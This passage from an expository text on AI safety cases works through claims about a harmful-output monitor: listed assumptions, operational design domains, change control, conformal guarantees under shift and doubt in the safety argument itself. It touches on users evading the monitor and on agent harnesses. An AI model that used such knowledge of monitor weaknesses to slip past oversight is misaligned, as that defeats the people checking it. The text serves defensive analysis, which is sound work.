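To support that commitment, a claim has to give the conditions of use, the version of the system, the period for which the claim is valid, the evidence for each assumption, and the observations that would lead the company to withdraw it. "The monitor will miss at most 1% of harmful outputs" contains none of these. A fuller version might read:

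> Monitor version 4, at its calibrated threshold, will miss on average at most 1% of the harmful outputs that AI system version 7.2 produces from 1 March to 31 May when employees of client firms use the system in English for customer support. "Harmful" is defined in the January labelling guide. The company will withdraw the claim if any assumption below is false or unverified, or if staff who read a full day's outputs find seven or more misses.

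| Assumption | Evidence | Who is responsible | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system has not changed since calibration | Daily comparison with the approved configuration | Platform team | Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Users bring the same mix of tasks | Weekly count of tasks by type | Operations team | A new type of task exceeds 1% of traffic |
| The 999 outputs include subtle harm as well as obvious harm | Second team's labels on a random sample of all traffic | Head of labelling | Second team finds a kind of harm missing from the 999 |
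| Nobody is adapting requests to evade the monitor | Scores hidden from users; weekly search for repeated near-copies | Security team | A leak of the scores, or a sustained attempt at evasion |

The names and numbers are invented, but each entry gives a member of staff something to do. The trigger is set at seven misses because, if the true miss rate is 1% and 200 harmful outputs arrive in a day, seven or more misses will occur on about one day in 230. Such a day is a good reason to suspend the claim and investigate. The 12 misses counted by hand in the earlier example would have exceeded this trigger.

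After the end date, 31 May, the company may no longer treat an absence of complaints as support for its claim. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a paper on binding AI agents to agreements, compares two records that a travel agent might keep. A record that a hotel confirmed a booking at a certain time remains true if the hotel cancels later, but a record that the booking is currently confirmed may not. Similarly, it will always be true that the monitor missed nine of 999 outputs in calibration, but a claim about today's outputs needs more recent support. The right interval before the end date depends on how fast the least stable assumption can change.

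A safety claim can state its scope in too much detail. The National Research Council's committee suggested, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. A claim with 40 conditions may be accurate but too complicated to review, and the company's staff will not check all 40 every week.

The choice of notation affects which of these entries a reader sees. In Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram format described earlier, the version and the conditions of use would go into context symbols and the rest into assumption symbols. Assumptions in this notation are unsubstantiated by definition, so the evidence column has no obvious place. The templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. It also treats a claim that the author asserts without justification as an assumption,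 but it has "side claims", which explain why a step in the argument is legitimate and need justification themselves.

One standard step in that notation, substitution, replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. The monitor's argument uses this step to replace a claim about new outputs with a claim about 999 old ones, and exchangeability is the side claim that makes them equivalent. An author who draws the argument this way has to support exchangeability with evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often omit side claims from outline diagrams to save space, so a reviewer who sees only the outline may miss the least certain part of the case.

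### Absolute, comparative and capability-limited claims

The 1% figure is an absolute claim, since it sets a limit without reference to any other system. A comparative claim would be that the monitor misses no larger a share of harmful outputs than the human reviewers it replaced. Lee and colleagues explain that such "no worse than baseline" reasoning is common for AI because evaluators often lack a settled right answer to test against. They instead compare the new system with an existing human or automated one, which nobody formally certified. Proposed legislation also uses comparative claims. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, reports that a US bill on automated trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers to make a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as vehicles without automation.

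A comparative claim can stay true under changes that would make an absolute one false. Suppose harmful outputs become subtler, the monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 6%, and the human reviewers' rate would have risen from 2% to 8%. The monitor is still better than the reviewers, but it now misses 12 harmful outputs a day instead of two. The comparison helps a company choose between them but is little comfort to the people harmed. A comparative claim must also compare both sides under the same conditions. A truck that drives itself only on dry motorways has an easier job than the average human driver, so its accident rate should be compared with that of human drivers on dry motorways.

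In a capability-limited claim, the company might argue that its AI system cannot produce working instructions for a weapon, so little harm results if the monitor misses an output on that subject. This claim does not require exchangeability, and it still holds if a user learns to evade the monitor. But it depends on the evaluators having found the system's real limits. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what such models can do after training, and that behaviour can change with prompting or further tuning. The claim should therefore lapse when the model or its tools improve, even if traffic and users stay the same.

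### The operational design domain

Engineers who certify vehicles call the conditions-of-use part of a claim the operational design domain. It lists the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, for example certain motorways, in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. The concept is central to UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as concerning a particular application in a specified environment, much as the older British definition does.

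In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the operational domain of a whole system and the operational design domain of the machine-learning component inside it. The second refines the first, because conditions written for a whole system are usually too coarse to guide the choice of data. For example, a flight manual might specify minimum visibility, but a model that finds runways in camera images also needs ranges for the angle of the sun and the wear on the runway markings. EASA regards a correct and complete definition of the component's domain as a prerequisite for adequate data, since engineers use it both to select training data and to monitor incoming data in service. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that they also ask what the system should not be used for. This is useful because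 a list of permitted conditions leaves the reader to guess about everything else.

Much of this framework is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a further issue of its guidance for comment, which extends to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing the joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States), were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

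EASA expects an applicant's test data to cover the whole operational design domain, but its guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method and applies it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing each variable into intervals gives 55,296,000 combinations.

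The researchers then reduced that number to 192,000 combinations by holding the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice. Next they removed combinations in which the aircraft could not come within 100 feet of each other vertically. With ten seconds to go, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of 533 feet, so height differences above 633 feet could be excluded. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. Their existing simulations, with 1.97 million data points, had reached 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The researchers had expected a low figure because those simulations were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations for engineers to test next.

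A combination counts as covered once one data point falls inside it, even if the advice was wrong. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### When the list omits the condition that matters

The reductions in the VerticalCAS study depend on the other aircraft flying level. If it can also descend at 3,200 feet a minute towards the first, the height limit at ten seconds rises from 633 to about 1,167 feet. Removing diverging encounters depends on level flight too, because an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute is not moving away from one above it that is descending faster. Stefani and colleagues note that their height formula would need the sum of both aircraft's speeds if the other aircraft could manoeuvre, and they present the study as a demonstration of the method. Still, engineers could test all 76,416 combinations and report 100% coverage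 without ever testing the system against another aircraft that was climbing or descending.

In that study, the missing condition was in the original table of variables. A condition that nobody thought to list is a bigger problem. Suppose users of the monitored AI system begin to ask for much longer outputs, and the monitor gives low scores to harmful passages deep inside a long text. The AI system and the mix of tasks haven't changed, the labels are good, and nobody is trying to evade detection, so every check in the table passes even though the miss rate rises to 6%.

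If the company's claim rests only on the listed conditions, it is false, because those conditions hold and the promised result does not. An author can avoid this by adding a general assumption such as "new outputs resemble the calibration outputs", which is roughly what exchangeability means. Longer outputs violate that assumption, so the claim becomes vacuously true, but nobody would have known to check the length. A general assumption covers the conditions that a specific list probably misses, but it is nearly impossible to check in full, while the list is easy to check.

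A practical claim needs both, and a direct check on results. Staff who read a full day's outputs at a 6% miss rate would find about 12 misses, well above the trigger of seven, even if nobody had thought about length. This check works because misses are fairly frequent and a single miss is survivable. Aviation engineers cannot wait for mid-air collisions to learn that their list was incomplete, so EASA has good reason to be so demanding about the list.

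### Changes approved in advance

An operational design domain limits where a system may work, but the system itself may also change. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this through predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers have been able to submit along with a device since a 2022 change in the law. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

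A plan for the monitor might allow engineers to recalibrate the threshold every month to the same 1% target, but not to change how the monitor scores outputs. If the plan specified only "monthly recalibration on 999 reviewed harmful outputs", it would also allow the earlier scheme, which recalibrated on blocked outputs alone and raised the true miss rate to about 12% in a year. To prevent that, the plan would have to require engineers to sample all traffic, including what the monitor let through, and to compare each recalibrated monitor with the originally approved version as well as last month's.

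Such a plan is harder to write for an application built on someone else's model, because the operator cannot describe changes that the supplier has not announced. The operator can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available for as long as the claim applies. Otherwise, the operator has to treat every update as grounds for withdrawing the claim.

### Whether stated assumptions become escape clauses

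A critic might still object that a list of assumptions gives the developer a way out. After an incident, the company could find a listed assumption that had failed and announce that its safety claim was correct. Software companies have a record of limiting their responsibility in this way. In 2007 the National Research Council found that Apple and Adobe provided software "as is" and "with all faults", that Google offered "no warranties whatsoever" for its services, and that Microsoft promised only that, for 90 days, its products would perform substantially as described in their accompanying materials. Those clauses openly limit legal liability, but a long enough list of assumptions could have much the same effect while looking like an engineering argument for safety.

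The objection is sound for some assumptions, such as "Nobody is adapting requests to evade the monitor" on a service open to the public. Somebody will probably try within the first week, so a claim that depends on this assumption would be vacuously true for most of the time it is in force. The same assumption is plausible when the users are employees of client firms, who log in under their own names and can lose access. Whether it is an escape clause depends on how likely it is to hold, who is checking it and what they will do if it fails, none of which is stated in the assumption itself.

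Ciliberto and colleagues face the same problem in a setting with much stronger proofs. In their design, an AI agent must supply a formal proof that an action keeps to an agreed contract before it can make a payment or send a document. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails. They prove that the contract's terms then hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, but this result is about a model of the payment system. For example, a payment can be within budget in the records even though the payment provider charges an extra fee.

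One proposal is for the parties to decide how to treat each remaining premise. They can prove it from more basic premises, assign responsibility for it to a named party, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or openly accept the risk. For the monitor, the company can prove the ranking theorem, make the platform team responsible for the configuration, use a second team to reduce labelling errors, and accept some risk from skilled attackers. Before signing, the parties record who accepts responsibility for each premise, what evidence supports it and what they will do if it fails. If the company later blames a failed assumption, others can use this record to identify who agreed to maintain it and check whether the company carried out the agreed response.

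This removes much, but not all, of the appeal of an escape clause. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, a promise to answer for a failure is not evidence that the failure won't happen, and compensation comes after the harm. If the parties cannot tell from the available records whether an assumption failed, they need further evidence or must accept that risk too. The most serious problem is that the people who accept a risk may not be the ones who bear it. Ciliberto and colleagues mention that an agreement can serve its parties while harming others, and this is the normal case for harmful AI outputs. A regulator or other representative of outsiders would need a say in which risks count as accepted. The scheme of responsibilities is also untested, since Ciliberto and colleagues leave its development and validation to later work.

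Gopinath proposes that after approval, the operator keep a record that marks every assumption as established, violated or unknown. An assumption whose evidence is missing or out of date would count as unknown. Under that rule, a manager cannot defend the monitor by saying that nobody has reported a problem. If no one has run the weekly count of tasks since April, the claim has lapsed. Gopinath also holds that revising a limit cannot erase an earlier violation. By the same reasoning, a company that adds an assumption after an incident can rely on it only from the day it was added.

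One of Gopinath's examples shows why an old approval is weak evidence. A supervisor oversees two AI agents that share a budget of 10, and signs only for totals up to 5. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor signs and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6, bringing the total to 8. The software permits this because it is within the budget, but the supervisor would have refused to sign, and the signed record still shows 2. A regulator who authorised a change control plan could end up in the same position after a year of permitted modifications. The signature is evidence about the system as it was on the day of signing, so a reviewer has to compare the current system with that one.

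Gopinath verified the underlying mathematics with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the network of proof checkers that would apply it to running systems is still a proposal. No proof checker can establish what users intend, so people will have to judge some of the assumptions. A claim that lapses whenever evidence goes out of date will lapse often, and each time these people will be under pressure to mark a doubtful assumption as established. The security team that watches for evasion should therefore not report to the manager whose product stops when the claim lapses.

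## Guarantees that weaken by degrees

If a claim lapses as soon as its assumption fails, a small failure voids it as completely as a large one. If one harmful output in a thousand comes from a new source, the outputs are no longer exchangeable and the monitor's 1% guarantee no longer applies, even though the miss rate can have risen by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers have also proved guarantees in which the promised risk grows with the size of the error in the assumption. These still apply when the assumption is slightly wrong, but someone has to put an upper bound on how wrong it is.

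### Adding the error to the risk

The usual measure of that error is total variation distance. Let *P* be the source of the calibration outputs and *Q* the source of the outputs that arrive in use. Any event, such as an output running to more than a page, has one probability under *P* and another under *Q*. The total variation distance *e* is the largest gap between the two for any event:

*e* = max over all events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

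It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common.

The basic result takes two steps. Once the engineers have fixed a threshold, a miss is an event like any other, so it is at most *e* more likely under *Q* than under *P*. The conformal guarantee limits the chance of a miss under *P*, averaged over possible calibration sets, to some target *a*. The average chance of a miss under *Q* is therefore at most

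*a* + *e*.

This argument treats the new output as independent of the calibration outputs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same bound holds for any data set within distance *e* of an exchangeable one.

Suppose 5% of harmful outputs are now of a new kind, absent from the 999 calibration cases, and the monitor misses half of them. It still misses 1% of the old kind. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%, or about seven misses a day instead of two. The distance between the old source and the new one is 5%, so the bound is 6%, or 12 misses a day. The bound is higher than the actual rate because it allows for a monitor that misses every output of the new kind, which would make the miss rate 5.95%. The engineers can use the bound once they know how common the new kind is, even if they don't yet know how often the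 monitor misses it.

The distance depends on what staff compare. If the client firms switch from English to French, no new text matches an old one and the distance is 1, which makes the bound useless. But whether the monitor misses a harmful output depends only on the output's suspicion score, and the scores of harmful outputs might be much the same in both languages. Barber and colleagues prove their results for the distance between scores, which is never larger than the distance between the raw data and often much smaller. However, staff can compare the scores of harmful outputs only after working out which of the new outputs are harmful.

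### Giving recent cases more weight

Last week's outputs usually resemble today's more than last year's do. Barber and colleagues therefore give each calibration case a weight *w* between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and set the threshold from weighted counts. The extra risk is then at most

(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data set and the same data set with case *i* and the new case swapped. Ordinary conformal prediction is the version with every weight equal to 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same result.

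The formula holds for any data, but this generality makes it looser. In the 5% example it gives a total of 10.7%, compared with 6% from the simpler argument. The extra risk can still be small when the data as a whole are clearly not exchangeable. Suppose harmful outputs differ slightly between odd and even days. With a long enough record, an analyst could prove the pattern, but swapping any one old case with the new one would hardly matter, so the extra risk is small. A failed test of exchangeability is therefore not in itself evidence of a large extra risk.

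Weights help most after an abrupt change. Suppose the 999 outputs arrived in order and the source changed completely just before the last 500. The formula allows up to 50 percentage points of extra risk with equal weights, but about 8 if the weights shrink by 0.5% for each step back in time. However, the calculation always counts the new case as a miss with a weight of 1, which uses up half of the 1% target under these shrinking weights. If the weights shrank by 1% a step, the new case would use up the whole target, and the monitor would have to block everything.

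Barber and colleagues tested weighted versions of conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, which drifted over two and a half years, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values and the weighted versions covered 89.0% and 89.3%. A harder test used voting changes in the 2020 US presidential election. They calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone, predicted the rest of the country, and gave more weight to counties with a similar population in 2016. With models fitted by least squares, weighting raised coverage from 74.3% to between 82% and 84%, which left the error rate at more than one and a half times its 10% target.

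### Known shifts and worst cases

If engineers can describe a shift exactly, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common that sort of input is in use relative to calibration. Suppose long texts made up 10% of the monitor's calibration outputs and now make up 30% of harmful outputs. Giving each long calibration case a weight of 3 and each short one 0.78 restores the full 1% guarantee. In a test on noise data from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target, coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data.

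This correction requires that the ratio be known or estimated well, that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, and that every sort of input that occurs in use could also have occurred in calibration. The monitor's new 5% breaks the last condition, because calibration contained no such cases to reweight. Guarantees can also weaken when some inputs were possible in calibration but rare. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a shift in which one small group of inputs has become about 21 times as common and the rest have barely changed. Some guarantees for a single calibration set scale with the largest ratio, so they are only as strong as they would be with 21 times fewer cases. For the monitor, that would mean about 48 outputs instead of 999.

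When nobody can describe the shift, engineers can guard against every shift up to a certain size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure size with a family of divergences, one of which is half the average squared amount by which the likelihood ratio differs from 1. If this is at most *ρ*, a miss rate of *a* can rise to at most

*a* + √(2*ρa*(1 − *a*)).

A shift that raises the monitor's miss rate from 1% to 3.45% has a *ρ* of at least 0.03. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% under every shift of that size, the engineers would have to set the threshold so that the monitor missed none of the 999 calibration outputs, whereas the ordinary rule allows nine misses. The stricter threshold would cause more false alarms.

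Cauchois and colleagues call choosing *ρ* a fundamental challenge. They suggest searching the existing data for groups on which the model does badly, and choosing a *ρ* large enough to protect them. They describe this method as heuristic. It assumes that future data will vary in the same ways as present data, which is reasonable for a change in the mix of users but much less so for an attack. If the true shift is larger than the chosen *ρ*, the guarantee weakens gradually.

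### A promise about the long run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the data altogether by adjusting the threshold as results come in. Applied to the monitor, their method keeps a working target, which starts at 1%. After each harmful output the target moves by

step size × (1% − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the monitor missed the output and 0 if it caught it. With their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working target by 0.495 percentage points and a catch raises it by 0.005. Three misses in quick succession push it below zero. The monitor then blocks everything until about 97 more harmful outputs have arrived, which takes half a day. This is why the method needs no assumptions: whatever the data do, too many misses lead to a temporary shutdown.

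The result guarantees only the average over a long period. After *T* harmful outputs, the observed miss rate is within about 0.995/(0.005 × *T*) of the target. After 1,000 outputs, that margin is 20 percentage points, so a miss rate of 20% would be consistent with the guarantee. Narrowing the margin to one point takes 19,900 outputs, or about 100 days, and staff have to label every harmful output in that time, including the ones the monitor let through. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses occur. A monitor that let everything through one day in 100 and blocked everything on the other 99 would have the same long-run rate as one that missed 1% every day.

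In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. When Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of 12 stocks, its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% even where a fixed threshold failed badly, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Guarantees over shorter periods require assumptions again. An earlier short-term result required, among other things, that the size of the shift be known and that the model never be refitted, conditions that *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls unrealistic. That paper's own short-term bound on coverage requires the miss rate to change smoothly with the threshold. Continual adjustment can also make a system worse. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues tested a different adaptive method, which forecast less accurately than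 the unadjusted model in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### What unlabelled data leave out

New outputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, so engineers would like to bound the error on new data from unlabelled examples alone. The best-known attempt is by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For a rule that classifies inputs, they prove that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + distance + *λ*.

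The distance compares old and new inputs, and engineers can estimate it without labels. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error that any single rule of the permitted type could achieve on the old and new data. Measuring it requires labels for the new data.

The *λ* term is necessary because labels can change meaning while the outputs stay the same. Suppose the company revises its labelling guide so that advice on drug doses now counts as harmful. The outputs are the same as before, so the distance is zero, but the monitor misses this category of harm. Only *λ* reflects the change, because no single rule can agree with both versions of the guide. An author who leaves out *λ* because it is probably small is assuming that the labels still mean the same thing.

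The methods therefore need different information, and they deal differently with the monitor's new kind of output.

| Method | What someone must know | Effect when 5% of harmful outputs are new |
|---|---|---|
| Simple *a* + *e* bound | A limit on the distance *e* | Risk of at most 6% |
| Weights fixed in advance | Roughly which old cases resemble new ones | Helps once recent calibration cases include the new kind |
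| Weights for a known shift | The likelihood ratio | Fails, since calibration has no cases of the new kind |
| Worst case over a set of shifts | A limit on the shift in scores | Keeps the 1% promise if the limit is high enough, with more false alarms |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The label of every harmful output, soon afterwards | Average returns towards 1% over months |
| Domain-adaptation bound | The value of *λ* | No figure until someone labels new outputs |

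### Failures in proportion

Software researchers have studied the same problem without probabilities. In reactive synthesis, a program automatically builds a controller from a specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller meets these guarantees". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the controller may stop serving any of them, because once the assumption is false, the controller satisfies the specification whatever it does. The synthesis program can use that freedom to produce a smaller circuit. A sensible controller would respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away.

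Robust synthesis also requires that a small violation of the assumptions cause only a small violation of the guarantees. One way to make this exact is to limit the ratio of time steps on which the guarantees fail to time steps on which the assumptions fail. If the limit is two, three steps with failed assumptions may cause at most six with failed guarantees. A stricter version, *k*-resilience, allows no guarantee to fail if at most *k* violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for the system to recover. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) instead grades how fully each condition holds, and requires the guarantee to reach at least the same grade as the assumption. The tool in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) ensures that a finite number of violations causes only a finite number of failures, which is a weak promise on its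 own because it sets no limit on the number of failures.

Counting works for planes because an operator can see when there are too many. Exchangeability is a property of the whole source and does not fail at a particular moment, so its failures can't be counted. Violations of some of the monitor's other assumptions are easier to count. For example, if the platform team always restores the approved configuration within a day, each unapproved change can cause at most about 200 misses, because at most that many harmful outputs arrive in a day. The company can promise this without knowing how the unapproved version behaves.

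### Ten thousand steps

AI agents act in long sequences, and an assumption can fail at any step. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, study software that checks each action an agent proposes before carrying it out. They prove that the system stays within safe limits as long as several assumptions hold, for example that the agent's proposals stay within an expected range. They then allow for failure. If the chance that some assumption fails at step *t* is at most *ε*ₜ, whatever has happened before, the chance of leaving the safe limits within *H* steps is at most

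*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*_H.

Multiplying the per-step limit by the number of steps gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, even if the steps are not independent. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per step, the bound is 1% for 100 steps and 10% for 1,000. At 10,000 steps it reaches 100%, which is uninformative because it holds for any system. Because the limit applies at each step regardless of what happened before, a tighter bound is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, but that is still too high to support a safety case. To promise at most 1% over 10,000 steps, the company needs a limit of one in a million per step.

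Zhong and Zhu insist that each *ε* needs outside justification and should not simply be copied from the failure rate in one experiment. In their own tests, the agent's proposals stayed within the expected range in 428 of 450 episodes, and with the full set of checks the system stayed within its limits in all 428. The assumption failed in the other 22 episodes, or 4.9%. If *ε* were 4.9% per episode, the bound would guarantee nothing after 21 episodes. They add that a type of failure the designers left out of the model has no known probability, so it can't simply be added to the sum.

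### The size of the error is an assumption too

"If *e* is at most 5%, the risk is at most 6%" is still a conditional guarantee. Its larger model class is an improvement because exact exchangeability is almost certainly false for a system in daily use, whereas a 5% limit may well be true. But if the limit is wrong, the 6% has no more support than the original 1% had.

Measuring *e* directly is seldom practical, and staff with enough labelled outputs to estimate the distance for harmful outputs could estimate the miss rate itself and would not need the bound. They can use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the weekly count of tasks by type, but it can mislead. Suppose a new type of task makes up 1% of traffic and is five times as likely as other tasks to produce harmful outputs. It then accounts for nearly 5% of harmful outputs, so the bound is close to 6%, but staff who estimated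 *e* from the traffic count would calculate a bound of 2%.

Past failures give some idea of how large *e* can be, because the bound implies that the distance is at least as large as any rise in the miss rate. Cauchois and colleagues cite a project that rebuilt the test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other, even though the researchers followed the original procedures. In the election test, coverage fell about 16 points short of its target. Coverage for the kidney-disease models described earlier fell at least 65 points short of its target. An allowance of 5% is therefore optimistic for a move to a new population. If an attacker studies the monitor, no allowance below 100% is safe without a separate argument about what the attacker can do.

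### Promises of one in a million

For a moderate risk, adding an allowance *e* to the promised miss rate is tolerable. A company that can tolerate 12 misses a day can plan around a bound of 6%. But if each miss could cause a catastrophe and the safety case promises a miss rate of one in a million, an allowance of just 1% raises the bound to 1.0001%, about ten thousand times the promised rate. Years of work to improve the promised rate to one in a billion would barely change the bound.

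Other measures of error only partly reduce this problem. Under the square-root formula, with *ρ* still at 0.03, a risk of one in a million becomes about 1 in 4,000. Barber and colleagues also prove a bound that multiplies the risk instead of adding to it. If up to a fraction *ε* of the calibration data is corrupt and the rest matches the data in use, the risk is at most *a*/(1 − *ε*), so 5% corruption raises the limit from one in a million to 1.05 in a million. But this bound covers only errors in the calibration set, so it gives no limit when the new kind of output appears in use and has no counterpart in calibration.

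The remaining option is to show that *e* itself is around one in a million. To be 95% confident that new kinds make up less than a millionth of harmful outputs, staff would have to examine about three million harmful outputs and find none of a new kind. That would take 41 years at 200 a day, and the source would have to stay the same throughout.

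## The probability that the safety argument is wrong

An allowance for shift covers an error that someone has thought of and put a limit on. The safety argument can still be wrong because it omits an assumption, uses a bad model or contains an arithmetic mistake. The risk figure it produces is the risk if the argument is sound. Anyone who acts on that figure also needs some idea of how likely the argument is to be unsound, and of what would happen if it were.

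### From a reported figure to a probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report whose authors put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the report's argument is sound. The figure in the report is P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. The reader needs P(*X*), which is

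P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The last term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

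As with an allowance for shift, further work on the reported figure hardly helps. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible only sets P(*X* | *A*) to zero and does not change the last term.

For the monitor described earlier, the correction is modest. If there is a 1% chance that its safety argument is unsound, and the monitor would miss 40% of cases if so, the expected miss rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or 1.39%. That is about 2.8 misses a day instead of two. If the promised miss rate were one in a million, the same doubt would raise the expected rate to 0.4%, four thousand times the promise. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend the analysis for risks with low probabilities and high stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth studying, unlike the same chance of a house fire.

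When a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. Doubt about a middling estimate is equally likely to move it in either direction.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(*A*), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (general background knowledge), its model (the theory applied to the case in hand) and its calculations. The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate for the purpose and the calculations are correct. If slips in calculation do not depend on the other two,

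P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

The monitor's theory is the mathematics of conformal risk control, its model is the assumption of exchangeability, and its calculations include the count of misses and the code that sets the threshold. The theory is close to certain, but the model is much less certain.

All three parts have failed in serious work. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers, who understood the physics well, left lithium-7's contribution out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within, so checking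 his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

The available error rates are rough. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Neither figure comes from safety cases, and a safety case's author could fairly claim to be more careful than average. But to claim a chance of error below one in a million, that author would need an error rate at least a thousand times lower than the lowest of these figures.

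Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated that the chance of it creating a particle able to convert the whole Earth into "strange matter" was at most 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the 2 in a billion limit. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. They repaired the argument and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, and P(*X* | not *A*) may be far below 1, but somebody has to show that it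 is.

### The worst case that fits an expert's belief

Bishop and colleagues avoid estimating that term by assuming the worst. In their set-up, an expert on software such as a reactor's protection system is willing to state one belief, with confidence 1 − *x*, that the software's probability of failure on demand is at most *y*. Engineers working on the wider plant want a single number for their own calculation.

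The number they need is the chance of failure on the next demand. It is the average of all the failure probabilities the software might have, weighted by how strongly the expert believes in each. The expert has said that a weight of 1 − *x* lies somewhere between 0 and *y*, and the remaining *x* somewhere between *y* and 1. The average is highest if all the weight in the lower range sits at its top end, *y*, and all the weight in the upper range sits at 1. That gives

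*y*(1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(*X* | not *A*) set to 1, which means that if the expert is wrong, the software fails every time.

| Expert's belief about the failure probability | Figure it supports for the next demand |
|---|---|
| 99% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 99.91% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
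| 99.9% confident that it is zero | 1 in 1,000 |

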